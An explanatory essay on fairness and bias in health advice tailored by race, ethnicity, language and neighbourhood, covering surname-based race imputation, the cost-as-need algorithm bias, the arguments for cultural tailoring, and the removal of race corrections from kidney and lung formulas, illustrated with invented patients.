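# Fairness and bias in health advice tailored by race, ethnicity, language and neighbourhood

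## How race, ethnicity, language and neighbourhood enter health advice

A health recommendation system is software that uses data about a person to select health advice, messages or services for them. Examples include phone apps that suggest meals or exercise, text-message programmes, disease-risk calculators, chatbots that answer medical questions, and the programs insurers use to choose which members get a call from a nurse. *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity* (Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues, 2025) lists the data these systems use: personal details such as age and income, medical history, context such as location and weather, and a log of the person's searches, likes and ratings. Some systems also use group attributes, which are recorded or inferred categories such as race, ethnicity, preferred language or home area. Whether that is fair depends a good deal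 on which decision the attribute influences and how the system obtained it.

### One patient, three decisions

Elena Yoder, an invented patient, is 52, grew up speaking Spanish in a Mexican American family, and lives in a mostly Hispanic part of an American city. Her surname was Garcia until she married. Her insurer's app reminds members about screening tests, and she is overdue for a bowel cancer test.

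The app has to select what to recommend. It might offer a stool test by post or a colonoscopy, and it might add a blood-sugar check if a risk model puts her chance of diabetes high enough. The message can be in Spanish or English, and it can give a plain fact about the test or a few lines about staying well for one's family. A person or a scoring system also has to select whom to contact. A notification costs nothing, but a nurse's phone call costs money, and the insurer may have staff for only 300 calls when 5,000 members are overdue.

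A mistake about Elena's ethnicity does different damage in each place. A reminder in the wrong language is a nuisance that she can see and probably fix in the settings. A wrong risk estimate may change her care without her noticing. If the score leaves her off the call list, she gets no call and sees no error to complain about. Each use of ethnicity also needs its own justification. A Spanish reminder may well help a Spanish speaker, but that is no reason to include ethnicity in her risk estimate.

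Writers on health communication also distinguish targeting from tailoring. Targeting means sending one version of a message to everyone in a group. Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou (2022), in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, describe a campaign that placed short videos about COVID-19 vaccines, with racially diverse physicians, as Facebook adverts in US ZIP codes with the highest COVID-19 death rates and majority Black or Latinx populations. The adverts reached nearly 10 million people in about three weeks. A White resident of one of those ZIP codes fell inside the target, and a Black resident of a mostly White suburb fell outside it. (Reach and reactions were the measures of success; they do not reveal how many people got vaccinated.)

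Tailoring means fitting advice to a person's own data, which may include group membership. For Elena, that would start with her age, the date of her last test and the language she asked for. Cultural tailoring fits a message to the values, language and experience of an ethnic or cultural group. It is an awkward mix of individual and group approaches, because the content comes from knowledge of a group and the software then applies it to an individual based on a label.

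### How the attributes reach the system

People can tell a health app their race and ethnicity. Researchers treat these self-reports as the standard for checking every other source, but most people never provide them. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used 2018–2022 data from BCBSMA, a Massachusetts health plan that covers about 3 million people a year. Race and ethnicity were self-reported for 19% of members and imputed for the other 81%.

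Race and ethnicity can be wrong or missing in medical records. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's recorded race with the answers of 4,333 parents and guardians at three health systems. Even under the most lenient of three matching rules, the record was wrong for up to one child in five at one system and up to one in nine at the other two. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* reports that about 63% of dependants in the US Military Health System had no race or ethnicity on file. Bad labels can also hide health problems. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites Scottish health records in which poor ethnicity data masked a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

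Part of the difficulty is that racial and ethnic categories differ from place to place. Two of the three children's health systems offered only "Hispanic" and "non-Hispanic" for ethnicity, while the third offered ten options. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, analysed 485 pages of responses from 42 respondents to a US government request for information on health algorithms and found no standard definition of race.

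Language is the easiest of the attributes to get right, since a person can state it and correct it. Errors arise mainly when developers infer it from ethnicity, because many Hispanic Americans prefer English. A patient's address is nearly always on file, and software can convert it to a census tract, a small statistical area. The software can then link the patient to census data about the people living there, sometimes condensed into an area deprivation score that ranks places by measures such as income, housing and education. These data describe the patient's neighbours and may not describe the patient.

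A system can infer characteristics such as race or ethnicity when nobody has asked about them. Advertising platforms do this from online behaviour, often without the user's knowledge. Gaysynsky and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which about 74% of Facebook users did not know that the company collected such information to target adverts. A chatbot may pick up cues from a name or dialect. Insurers and health researchers in the United States mostly use an older technique that needs only a surname and an address.

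### Guessing race from a surname and an address

The technique is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, developed this version of it because commercial health plans needed their members' race and ethnicity to address disparities, and often lacked the information. The aim is the probability that a person belongs to group $r$, given surname $s$ and home area $g$. Bayes' rule starts from the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it by how common the area is as a home for members of that group who bear that surname, $P(g \mid r, s)$. No one publishes that last quantity, so the method assumes that within a group surname and area are independent, and puts $P(g \mid r)$ in its place. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race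 Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the full formula, which comes down to

$$P(r \mid s, g) \;\propto\; P(r \mid s) \times P(g \mid r)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities themselves, one works out the product for every group and divides each product by their total, so that the results add up to one.

Elena's case shows how this works. Almost 98% of people named Yoder are White (Census Bureau, *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity*, 2017), and 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic (Census Bureau, *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The other figures below are invented. Suppose that her census tract is home to 50 of every million Hispanic Americans, 4 of every million White Americans and 4 of every million people in all other groups. The tract would then have about 4,000 people, about three-quarters of them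 Hispanic.

| Surname | Group | Share of surname | Living in tract, per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoder | White | 0.98 | 4 | 3.92 | 88% |
| Yoder | Hispanic | 0.01 | 50 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Yoder | Other | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Garcia | Hispanic | 0.91 | 50 | 45.5 | 99% |
| Garcia | White | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | under 1% |
| Garcia | Other | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | under 1% |

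When Elena marries and changes her surname, her estimated probability of being Hispanic falls from 99% to 11%, even though her address stays the same. This kind of error is common. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked an extended version of the method, which also uses first names, against the self-reported race of voters in six southern states. It correctly classified 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women, and 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women. Dasanaike also looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina, where old voter files preserve earlier surnames. These women were in almost exactly Elena's position, having changed their surname and living with a man of another race who shared it. The method classified 10.9% of them correctly using their current surnames and 50.6% using their earlier ones.

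The independence assumption also causes errors, because relatives and people of similar origin tend to live near each other. In *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, Greengard and Gelman (2023) give the example that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. They found that BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida counties and was off by at least 25% in nearly half of all counties there.

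Elliott and colleagues tested the method on 1.9 million members of a national health plan and reported a concordance of 0.93, which means that for a randomly chosen member and non-member of a group, the method gives the member the higher probability 93% of the time. They noted that it works less well for Native American and multiracial people. Concordance measures ranking, but an app that must choose a message needs a label for each person. Xin and colleagues, again using first names as well, gave each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the most likely label. About 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, nearly a third, as White. Such errors tend to place people in the majority group because a surname shared by Black and White Americans usually has more White bearers.

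The method works better for estimating totals, which is what it was designed to do. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 is given an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being White. For a hundred such people, adding up the probabilities gives 81 Hispanic members, which may be about right, but labelling all hundred as Hispanic would be wrong for 19 of them. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* states that the method "is not designed to assign race/ethnicity to individual records". The label is therefore too unreliable for an insurer to use in deciding what Elena receives. An insurer can still use the method to measure whether its Hispanic members get fewer screening tests, though the errors may still distort the result.

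### Where bias comes from

A system with correct labels can still be unfair if it has too little data on a group. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which offers a user whatever similar users liked before, so a new recommender has no earlier users to draw on. Sehgal, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Crowdsourcing to Seed and Align an Algorithm*, faced this "cold start problem" when building a prevention app for Black and Hispanic adults. Seeding it with general data would have given these users content that suited the White majority, and the team could find no public data on what the intended users wanted. They therefore used an online labour market to pay 985 Black and Hispanic people $6.74 each to rate health articles, and collected the ratings they needed in 64 days. This was cheap but only partly solved the problem, because the average respondent was 32 and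 more than four in five had been to college, so the ratings include rather few from people like Elena.

Race can also enter health advice through a proxy, which is a variable that carries information about another. A postcode carries information about race, for example, so deleting race from a model leaves much of the information in place. Respondents told Jain and colleagues that algorithms may be biased whether or not they include race. The link can be indirect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict stroke. These variables are not relevant to stroke, but they identify people who see doctors often, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who seldom do.

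A program can also learn from past responses. Suppose the insurer has always written to everyone in English, and Spanish speakers opened 3% of its reminders while English speakers opened 9%. A program that ranks members by their chance of responding will put Spanish speakers at the bottom and stop writing to them, so it will never collect the data that could correct the ranking. There is some reason to think the ranking would be badly wrong. In a flu vaccination campaign that Gaysynsky and colleagues discuss, the Spanish-language posts drew especially high engagement, possibly because Spanish speakers so seldom see health information in their own language.

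The best-documented source of bias is a poorly chosen prediction target. A model learns from past outcomes, but the data often lack the outcome that matters, such as how much care a person needs, so developers use a substitute. When the substitute tracks that outcome less well in one group than in another, the result is label bias.

### Cost in place of need

The standard case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that a commercial program had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.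 This corresponds to the decision in Elena's app about whom to contact.

The test was whether a given score meant the same state of health in both groups. With $Y$ for health, $R$ for the score, and $B$ and $W$ for Black and White patients, an unbiased score satisfies

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B].$$

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so they could understate illness in people who get less care, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients. The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness closed. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

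The program predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. Its predictions were well calibrated for cost, meaning that they agreed with outcomes, for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they faced barriers to getting care and had less trust in it. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate their need.

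The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the outcome each predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. (The 46.5% is higher because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance.) The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but did little to correct the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random at each score level.

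The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This improvement did not require adding race to the model, although finding the problem required knowing the patients' race.

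### Three positions

People disagree about when a system may use a group attribute. Some hold that advice should fit groups as well as individuals, since a system that ignores ethnicity and language tends to suit the majority. Sehgal and colleagues chose not to hide race from their recommender, arguing that race and ethnicity shape health. Others hold that people with the same medical facts should get the same advice, and that a racial label is a poor substitute for causes a model could measure directly. A third group would allow the use of group membership under a condition called fair use, which requires that each group do at least as well with its own personalised predictions as with a generic model or another group's predictions. Much of the disagreement is factual: whether messages aimed at an ethnic group help or put people off, whether race or neighbourhood makes a recommendation more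 accurate, whether chatbots change their advice when only the user's apparent identity changes, and whether the advice is as good in Spanish as in English. The rest is about standards and law: whether fairness means equal treatment, equal accuracy or a gain for everyone, who should get a nurse's call when there aren't enough for everyone, and which of these uses a court would allow.

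## The case for tailoring advice to groups

Supporters of tailoring by group argue that no health advice is neutral. Whoever writes it has to choose a language, example meals, pictures and a reason to act, and these choices usually suit the majority. Suppose an app sends every user the same diet plan in English, with a tip to go jogging after work. Some users can follow it as it stands, but others have to translate it, replace half the ingredients and find a street where it is safe to run. Supporters consider this unequal treatment because the same advice is more useful to some people than to others.

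Many people who receive health advice agree. *The Role of Culture in Health Communication* (Kreuter and McClure, 2004) cites a national phone survey in which 71% of African Americans felt that most media aimed their health coverage at a mainly White audience. The survey predates health apps, but the complaint may well apply to them too. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that health recommenders have had limited reach and effectiveness among racial and ethnic minorities. *Benefits of mHealth Co-design for African American and Hispanic Adults* reports that, in the United States, Hispanic and African American adults are more likely than White adults to look up health information on their phones, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation there.

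### Why relevance should matter

The standard account of why tailoring might work comes from Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman (1999), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. They build on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people think harder about information that seems relevant to them, remember it for longer and are more likely to make a lasting change. Tailoring removes material that does not apply to the reader, so what remains is more relevant, gets more attention and is more likely to have an effect. If it also meets the reader's particular needs, it can help with motivation and skills. In one of their examples, a woman deciding whether to have a genetic test for breast cancer risk should not have to read pages about what her results would mean for her children if she has none and plans none.

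Kreuter and colleagues argue for tailoring advice to individuals, and their evidence is also about individuals. They took data on 190 smokers among primary care patients in Missouri and worked out which messages a tailoring program would have sent each one, based on readiness to quit, level of addiction, motives, obstacles and past attempts. For 186 of the 190, the set of messages would have been unique. None of those five variables is a group attribute. Kreuter and colleagues warn that targeting a demographic group assumes its members are alike, and that this assumption is largely unfounded for some populations. The case for tailoring advice to groups therefore needs the further premise that knowing a person's group helps predict what that person will find relevant.

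*Tailored and targeted health communication* (2003) reports that tailored messages make people think more than untailored ones do, but that an untailored message that happens to fit the reader has a similar effect. Supporters can therefore argue that if a generic leaflet fits most White, English-speaking readers, those readers already get the benefit of tailoring, and tailoring for other groups would extend it to them. The benefit may be modest, since *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), which pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, found a correlation of only 0.074 between tailoring and behaviour change.

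### Surface and deep structure

In *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (1999), Resnicow and colleagues distinguish two levels at which a message can fit a culture. Surface structure covers what an outsider can observe, such as the people, places, language, music, food and clothing that a group knows and likes. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour in question. Matching the surface structure makes people more willing to accept a message, and addressing the deep structure makes it matter to them.

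Kreuter and McClure divide the techniques more finely. Here is how each might change Elena Yoder's bowel cancer reminder:

| Approach | What changes | Elena's reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | Images, colours and other packaging | A photograph of a Mexican American woman of about her age |
| Evidential | Figures about the group | The number of Hispanic Americans who get bowel cancer each year |
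| Linguistic | Language | Spanish text |
| Sociocultural | The values and circumstances the message builds on | A few lines about staying well for her family |

The last of these corresponds to deep structure. Kreuter and McClure caution that adapting language alone can give people access to a programme that still does not suit them.

*Smart Walk*, a phone-based exercise programme for African American women, used both surface and deep tailoring. Its surface features included photographs of African American women exercising and a local woman who presented the weekly videos. At the deep level, it addressed racial pride, the expectation that women look after others, and norms about appearance, including hair care. Hair care can be a practical reason to avoid sweating, but a generic exercise app would be unlikely to mention it.

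Deep structure is much harder to get right. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* describes a team that could change the food, climate and communities on screen but made almost no changes to reflect family structures, household finances or gender roles. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* notes that many adaptations stop at the surface. Developers who want to go further have little help. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a systematic review of guidance, found no document with a specific method for applying the distinction between surface and deep structure. This is a problem for the case for tailoring, because software can easily swap a photograph or a language, but according to the theory behind tailoring, those changes should have less effect.

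Deep structure also carries more risk of stereotyping. A message about family assumes that Elena puts her family first, and she may not. Kreuter and McClure themselves call race and other demographic data "at best only a crude proxy for culture". They describe a more careful trial with 1,227 African American women. The researchers used group membership to choose the questions, which covered how much each woman valued spirituality, collectivism and racial pride, and how she thought about time. Some of the women then received a health magazine tailored to their individual answers. This is probably the most defensible form of cultural tailoring, though it requires people to fill in a questionnaire.

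### Conditions as well as preferences

Figueroa and colleagues want recommenders to account for much more than culture. Most existing systems use age, gender and health behaviour, and advise people to change their behaviour. People with little money and many other demands on them are less likely to benefit from such advice. Figueroa and colleagues therefore apply the socioecological model, a public health framework in which a person's health depends on family, community and society as well as on individual choices.

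For an individual, a diet recommender could take account of the person's food budget and the dishes they grew up with, and an exercise recommender could offer indoor routines where the streets are unsafe. For family and friends, a system could consider who shares the household, or put patients in touch with others who have the same condition. In a community, developers could use shopping data to help local grocers decide how much fresh produce to stock, or work with the city to identify suitable walking routes. Across society, policymakers could use the data to find where clinics or healthy food are lacking, provided the system reaches people whom health datasets usually miss.

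They also propose changes to how developers work. Intended users should take part throughout, from choosing features to testing them, but a review of 51 health recommenders found that only 10 had recruited users during development. Developers should question medical assumptions that may not suit everyone. For example, some people would find mental health support more accessible if it included religious practice. Users should be able to decide which data to provide and which part of their health to work on. Developers should also report whether their system narrows or widens health gaps, which includes checking that the intended users have a decent internet connection.

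All this is a proposal that offers selected examples but no test of a system built to the full design. Some of it is guesswork. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that recommendations may work better if they draw on people of similar ethnic or economic background, but the patient network they cite did not report its users' demographics. Much of the proposal also needs no group attribute. For example, an exercise app should take into account whether Elena has somewhere safe to walk, but asking her is a better way to find out than inferring it from her ethnicity.

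### Asking the intended users first

Sehgal and colleagues put one part of this programme into practice by collecting ratings from Black and Hispanic adults before launching their app, which recommends articles from MyHealthfinder, a free US government collection in English and Spanish. Each of the 500 Black and 485 Hispanic respondents chose three health goals from a list of 24. They read three articles on each goal, plus six picked at random from the whole collection, and rated each article for how important it was and how feasible it would be to use. They also searched the collection and rated what they found. A new user can then start with articles that respondents of similar background, goals and health history rated highly, and the recommendations adjust as the user adds ratings.

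The respondents rated 92 articles. Black and Hispanic respondents both rated "Reduce Your Risk of Stroke" highest for importance and feasibility, and "Manage Stress" was in the top five for both groups on both measures. The other three articles in the top five differed between the groups on each measure. Black respondents favoured articles on screening and on avoiding infections during medical care, while Hispanic respondents favoured those on blood pressure checks and on asking a doctor about aspirin.

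These lists are weak evidence that the groups want different things, because they were reported without a test of whether the differences exceed chance. The study also had no White respondents, so it could not show that a recommender seeded with majority preferences would have gone wrong. The team had not yet compared its seeded recommender with a generic one. "Get Screened" was in the Black respondents' top five on both measures but in neither of the Hispanic respondents' lists, so a recommender that followed the ratings closely might also show someone like Elena less about screening when she is overdue for a test.

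The study made it harder to justify ignoring minority users on grounds of cost, because a comparable government health survey costs roughly 6 to 15 times as much per response.

Consulting users can also correct what developers assume about them. Pathak, Aguilera and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Messaging Content for a Physical Activity Smartphone App*, drafted 200 text messages to encourage low-income patients with diabetes and depression to be more active. Some appealed to the individual and others to family or friends. Ten clinic patients, half of them Spanish speakers, discussed what kept them from exercising and sorted a sample of the messages by how much they liked them. The main obstacles were physical limitations, chronic pain and depression. After a trial with eight more patients, a check by 134 online workers and expert ratings, 54 messages remained. Several still mention loved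 ones, but others deal with pain, an obstacle that developers could not have deduced from the patients' ethnicity.

### Tailoring for people with less money

The newest overview of the field, *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions* (Van Mellaert, Kreuzberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 papers on 27 programmes, mostly from the United States. The programmes were for people with low incomes, limited education or insecure work who had or were at risk of conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. The review excluded programmes tailored only to culture, but 15 of the 27 described their intended users partly by race or ethnicity.

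Of the 27 programmes, 24 made some adjustment for social and economic circumstances. Fourteen translated or simplified the language, and nine adapted the content, for example by considering what food costs. Most made these decisions at the design stage, so everyone in the programme got the same simplified version. Only seven adjusted anything to a person's answers at the start, usually the language, and two used a person's current location to suggest places to exercise. Most of this is targeting, which can still give some people in the group advice that doesn't suit them. In one diabetes programme, people were unhappy with uniform material for readers with low health literacy, because those who had lived with the disease for years already knew most of it.

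Van Mellaert and colleagues attribute this rigidity partly to technology. In 26 of the 27 programmes, the software followed rules its designers wrote, such as which reply to send when a user misses a goal. The other programme, for which Pathak and colleagues wrote their messages, learned from users' responses which kind of text to send. None of the 27 used a language model, but Van Mellaert and colleagues think such models could tailor the length, tone and difficulty of messages to each person's reading skills or community. That could end the need for a single version per group. They add that the models would need guardrails to keep advice accurate and within approved medical guidelines, and that poorer people are often missing from training data, which could make existing biases worse.

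Their remedy is to make community members part of the research team, which they say will ensure that the tools are "bias-free". This is too optimistic, because a community partner can spot a patronising message by reading it but cannot tell from one conversation whether the model would have given someone else better advice. They also recommend checking a model's performance on data from the intended group, which is more reliable.

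### What supporters have to show

Evidence that tailoring itself helps is still limited. Only 12 of the 27 programmes evaluated their tailoring, mostly by asking users what they thought, and only four compared the tailored version with an untailored one. In one of those four, people whose messages mentioned nearby places to exercise walked more.

The case for tailoring advice to groups depends on three conditions. First, generic advice must leave some groups with worse health or health behaviour, not just less satisfied with what they read. Second, tailored advice must work better than well-written plain advice, which trials would have to show. Third, a group attribute must add information that the app could not get by asking about language, budget or beliefs. Otherwise, the app has no need to record or guess it. A message built on assumed Mexican American values may well fail the third condition,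 and an app that guesses ethnicity from surnames would not send it to Elena.

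## The case for the same advice on the same medical facts

A medical formula that uses Elena Yoder's ethnicity can change what her doctor thinks she needs, which is more serious than an odd message from an app that misjudges her values. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) describes a calculator that estimates a person's chance of breaking a bone in the next ten years. The American version multiplied a woman's risk by 0.53 if she was Hispanic, 0.50 if she was Asian and 0.43 if she was Black. If it gave a White woman with Elena's age, weight and medical history a 10% risk, it would give Elena 5.3%, and her doctor would have less reason to treat her for weak bones.

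Some medical tools adjust their results for the patient's race, which doctors call race correction. Vyas and colleagues list 13 tools that used it. Opponents hold that two patients with the same medical facts should get the same advice, whatever their race.

### Why race makes a poor input

Race is a social category that matches biology poorly. Geneticists find more variation within racial groups than between them. Doctors also can't always tell which category a patient belongs in. Vyas and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't say whether a doctor should apply the race correction to a patient with a White mother and a Black father. The fracture calculator had no estimates for Native American or multiracial patients. Medical records often list a patient's race incorrectly, so some patients get a correction meant for people of another race.

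A race correction can also build the effects of past neglect into a formula, which Vyas and colleagues call "baking inequity into the system". Developers look at past outcomes, notice that race predicts them and add race to the formula. One calculator for heart surgeons gave the risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation as 0.492% for a White patient and 0.586% for an otherwise identical Black patient. Its developers admitted that they did not know why outcomes differed. If part of the reason was that Black patients had gone to worse hospitals, the calculator would present the results of worse care as a fact about the patient, and a surgeon who saw the higher figure might decide not to operate.

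It is less clear how often this has happened. Vyas and colleagues mostly describe what corrections could do, and one professional organisation told Jain and colleagues that minority patients had not lost access to heart surgery in a decade of using models that include race. Some corrections were wrong, though. A score for kidney stones added 3 of a possible 13 points for patients who were not Black, but a later study found that race did not predict stones.

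### The kidney formula

The best-known race correction raised Black patients' estimated kidney function. Measuring kidney function directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The estimate, called eGFR, is roughly the number of millilitres the kidneys filter each minute. Researchers had found more creatinine, on average, in Black people's blood than in White people's, and concluded that the same reading meant healthier kidneys in a Black patient. One equation therefore multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210, and a later one by 1.159. Later analyses cast doubt on a common explanation for the difference, that Black people are more muscular. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, add that the original studies did not account for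 other possible causes, such as diet.

Take Denise Carter, an invented Black patient whose blood test, age and sex give her an eGFR of 18 before any correction. The later equation raises it to

$$18 \times 1.159 = 20.9.$$

In the United States, patients with failing kidneys can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. A White woman with Denise's blood test result already qualifies, but Denise has to wait until her uncorrected result falls to about 17.3. If she loses 2 points a year, she will qualify about 16 months later than a White woman whose kidneys are failing at the same rate. The correction could also delay her referral to a kidney specialist, because she would have to be sicker to reach any given cut-off.

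In September 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations took race out of the calculation. The replacement is a new equation, so Denise's result would not be exactly 18. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the national waiting list, required race-free estimates for new patients from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to look for Black patients already on the list who had lost time. A patient qualified if a formula with race had put their eGFR above 20 and one without race would have put it at 20 or below. Good Morning America reported that one woman's official start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

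### What happened to patients

In the newest national follow-up, published in March 2026, Khazanchi and colleagues analysed data on 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, according to HealthDay (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. The researchers compared transplant trends before and after the policy began, and found an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. Rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups, so the decline probably had little to do with the policy.

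This is fairly good evidence that restoring lost waiting time got more Black patients a kidney. It does not show whether the new equation is more accurate, because the study measured the effect of restoring the time. The correction also missed many people. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital got time back, while 104 got none because the necessary laboratory records were missing. Patients who had never reached the waiting list had no waiting time to correct. McGovern reported in *From Equation to Equity* (October 2026) that health systems had adopted the new equation unevenly.

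### The lung formula

Lung tests had a similar correction. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the volume expected for someone of that age, sex and height. In the United States, the software lowered the expected volume by 10–15% for Black patients and by 4–6% for Asian patients. Suppose a Black man blows out 3.2 litres when the expected volume is 4.0 litres, which gives him a score of 80%. A 12% correction lowers the expected volume to 3.52 litres and raises his score to 91%, so the same lungs look healthier.

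Correcting lung tests for race treats lower readings as normal for some groups. If dirty air or dangerous work has damaged many people's lungs in such a group, the correction will hide the damage. In 2023, a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society concluded that doctors should not consider race or ethnicity when interpreting these tests. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same change in assessing lung damage caused by work. That could help some Black workers and hurt others, since a worse score may bring disability pay but may also disqualify a person from a job.

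KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have given up race-based tools. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that race-free equations for heart risk became standard in March 2026.

### If only her race were different

The idea behind all these changes is that advice should stay the same if only the patient's race changed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned it into a formal test. Let $A$ be a person's race, $X$ everything else the system observes about them, and $\hat{Y}$ the system's output, such as a risk score or a piece of advice. Let $U$ stand for background factors that nobody observes and that race does not affect. The system is counterfactually fair if, for a person with race $a$ and data $x$,

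$$\Pr[\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x] = \Pr[\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x]$$

for every output $y$ and every other race $a'$. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ stands for the person's race, real on the left and imagined on the right. Both sides describe the same real person, and the right-hand side gives the probability of each output if that person's race had been $a'$.

Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations for how race and the background factors produce everything else. An analyst estimates the person's background factors from the data, then changes race in the model and recomputes whatever race affects. The analyst then runs the system on the new data and compares the new output with the original.

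The kidney formula with the multiplier fails this test, unless changing the patient's race would also change their creatinine by exactly enough to cancel the multiplier. The test is harder to apply to most other advice, because it is unclear what else about Denise would stay the same if she were White. In the United States, race affects where people live, what they earn and how doctors treat them, all of which affect their health.

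Suppose Denise's blood pressure is 150, bad housing and discrimination account for 10 points of it, and her clinic treats anyone above 145. In the imagined world where she is White, her blood pressure is 140 and the clinic does not treat her. The advice differs between the two worlds, so the clinic's rule is counterfactually unfair, even though it treats Black and White patients with the same blood pressure alike. A rule that subtracted the 10 points would be counterfactually fair, but it would leave Denise untreated with a blood pressure of 150.

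That would be a bad way to practise medicine. The definition works better for Kusner and colleagues' main example, predicting law students' grades. If discrimination has lowered an applicant's test score, there is a case for estimating what the score would have been without it. But high blood pressure damages arteries whatever caused it, and the doctor has to treat the pressure the patient actually has.

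People who want the same advice on the same medical facts therefore need a narrower test that changes the racial label and keeps the medical facts fixed. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of their definition that allow race to affect a decision by some routes and not others, but someone still has to choose the routes. Blood pressure is clearly a medical fact, but it is harder to say whether a patient's address, insurance or record of missed appointments should count as one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the definition has no clear meaning until someone decides which imagined worlds to compare. Data cannot determine which to choose, because many different causal models can fit the same observations.

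The effect of perceived race is easy to test. Researchers can change the name on a job application and leave the rest alone, and audits of chatbots do much the same with patients' questions. But this test is narrow, because perceived race is only part of how race affects a person's life.

### Remove it, replace it or forbid it

Opponents of race correction agree about the kidney multiplier but disagree about whether a medical formula should ever include race. Some want to remove it from medical formulas, as the American Academy of Pediatrics decided in 2020 to do throughout its guidelines. Vyas and colleagues state that doctors should not ignore race, and they want researchers to keep recording it to find unequal care. They would allow a correction only if it rested on strong evidence, had a plausible cause and would reduce health inequities.

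Others want to replace race with the factors it stands in for. The best example is a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The original lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. The study behind it had found that marital status and type of insurance also predicted success, but the developers left those out. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that chronic high blood pressure explained the difference in risk, and in 2021 it replaced race in the calculator. The lower estimate now applies to women of any race who have chronic high blood pressure. Something similar may be possible for donated kidneys. The national index rated kidneys from Black donors as more likely to fail, and some researchers have proposed testing for variants of the APOL1 gene instead of using race.

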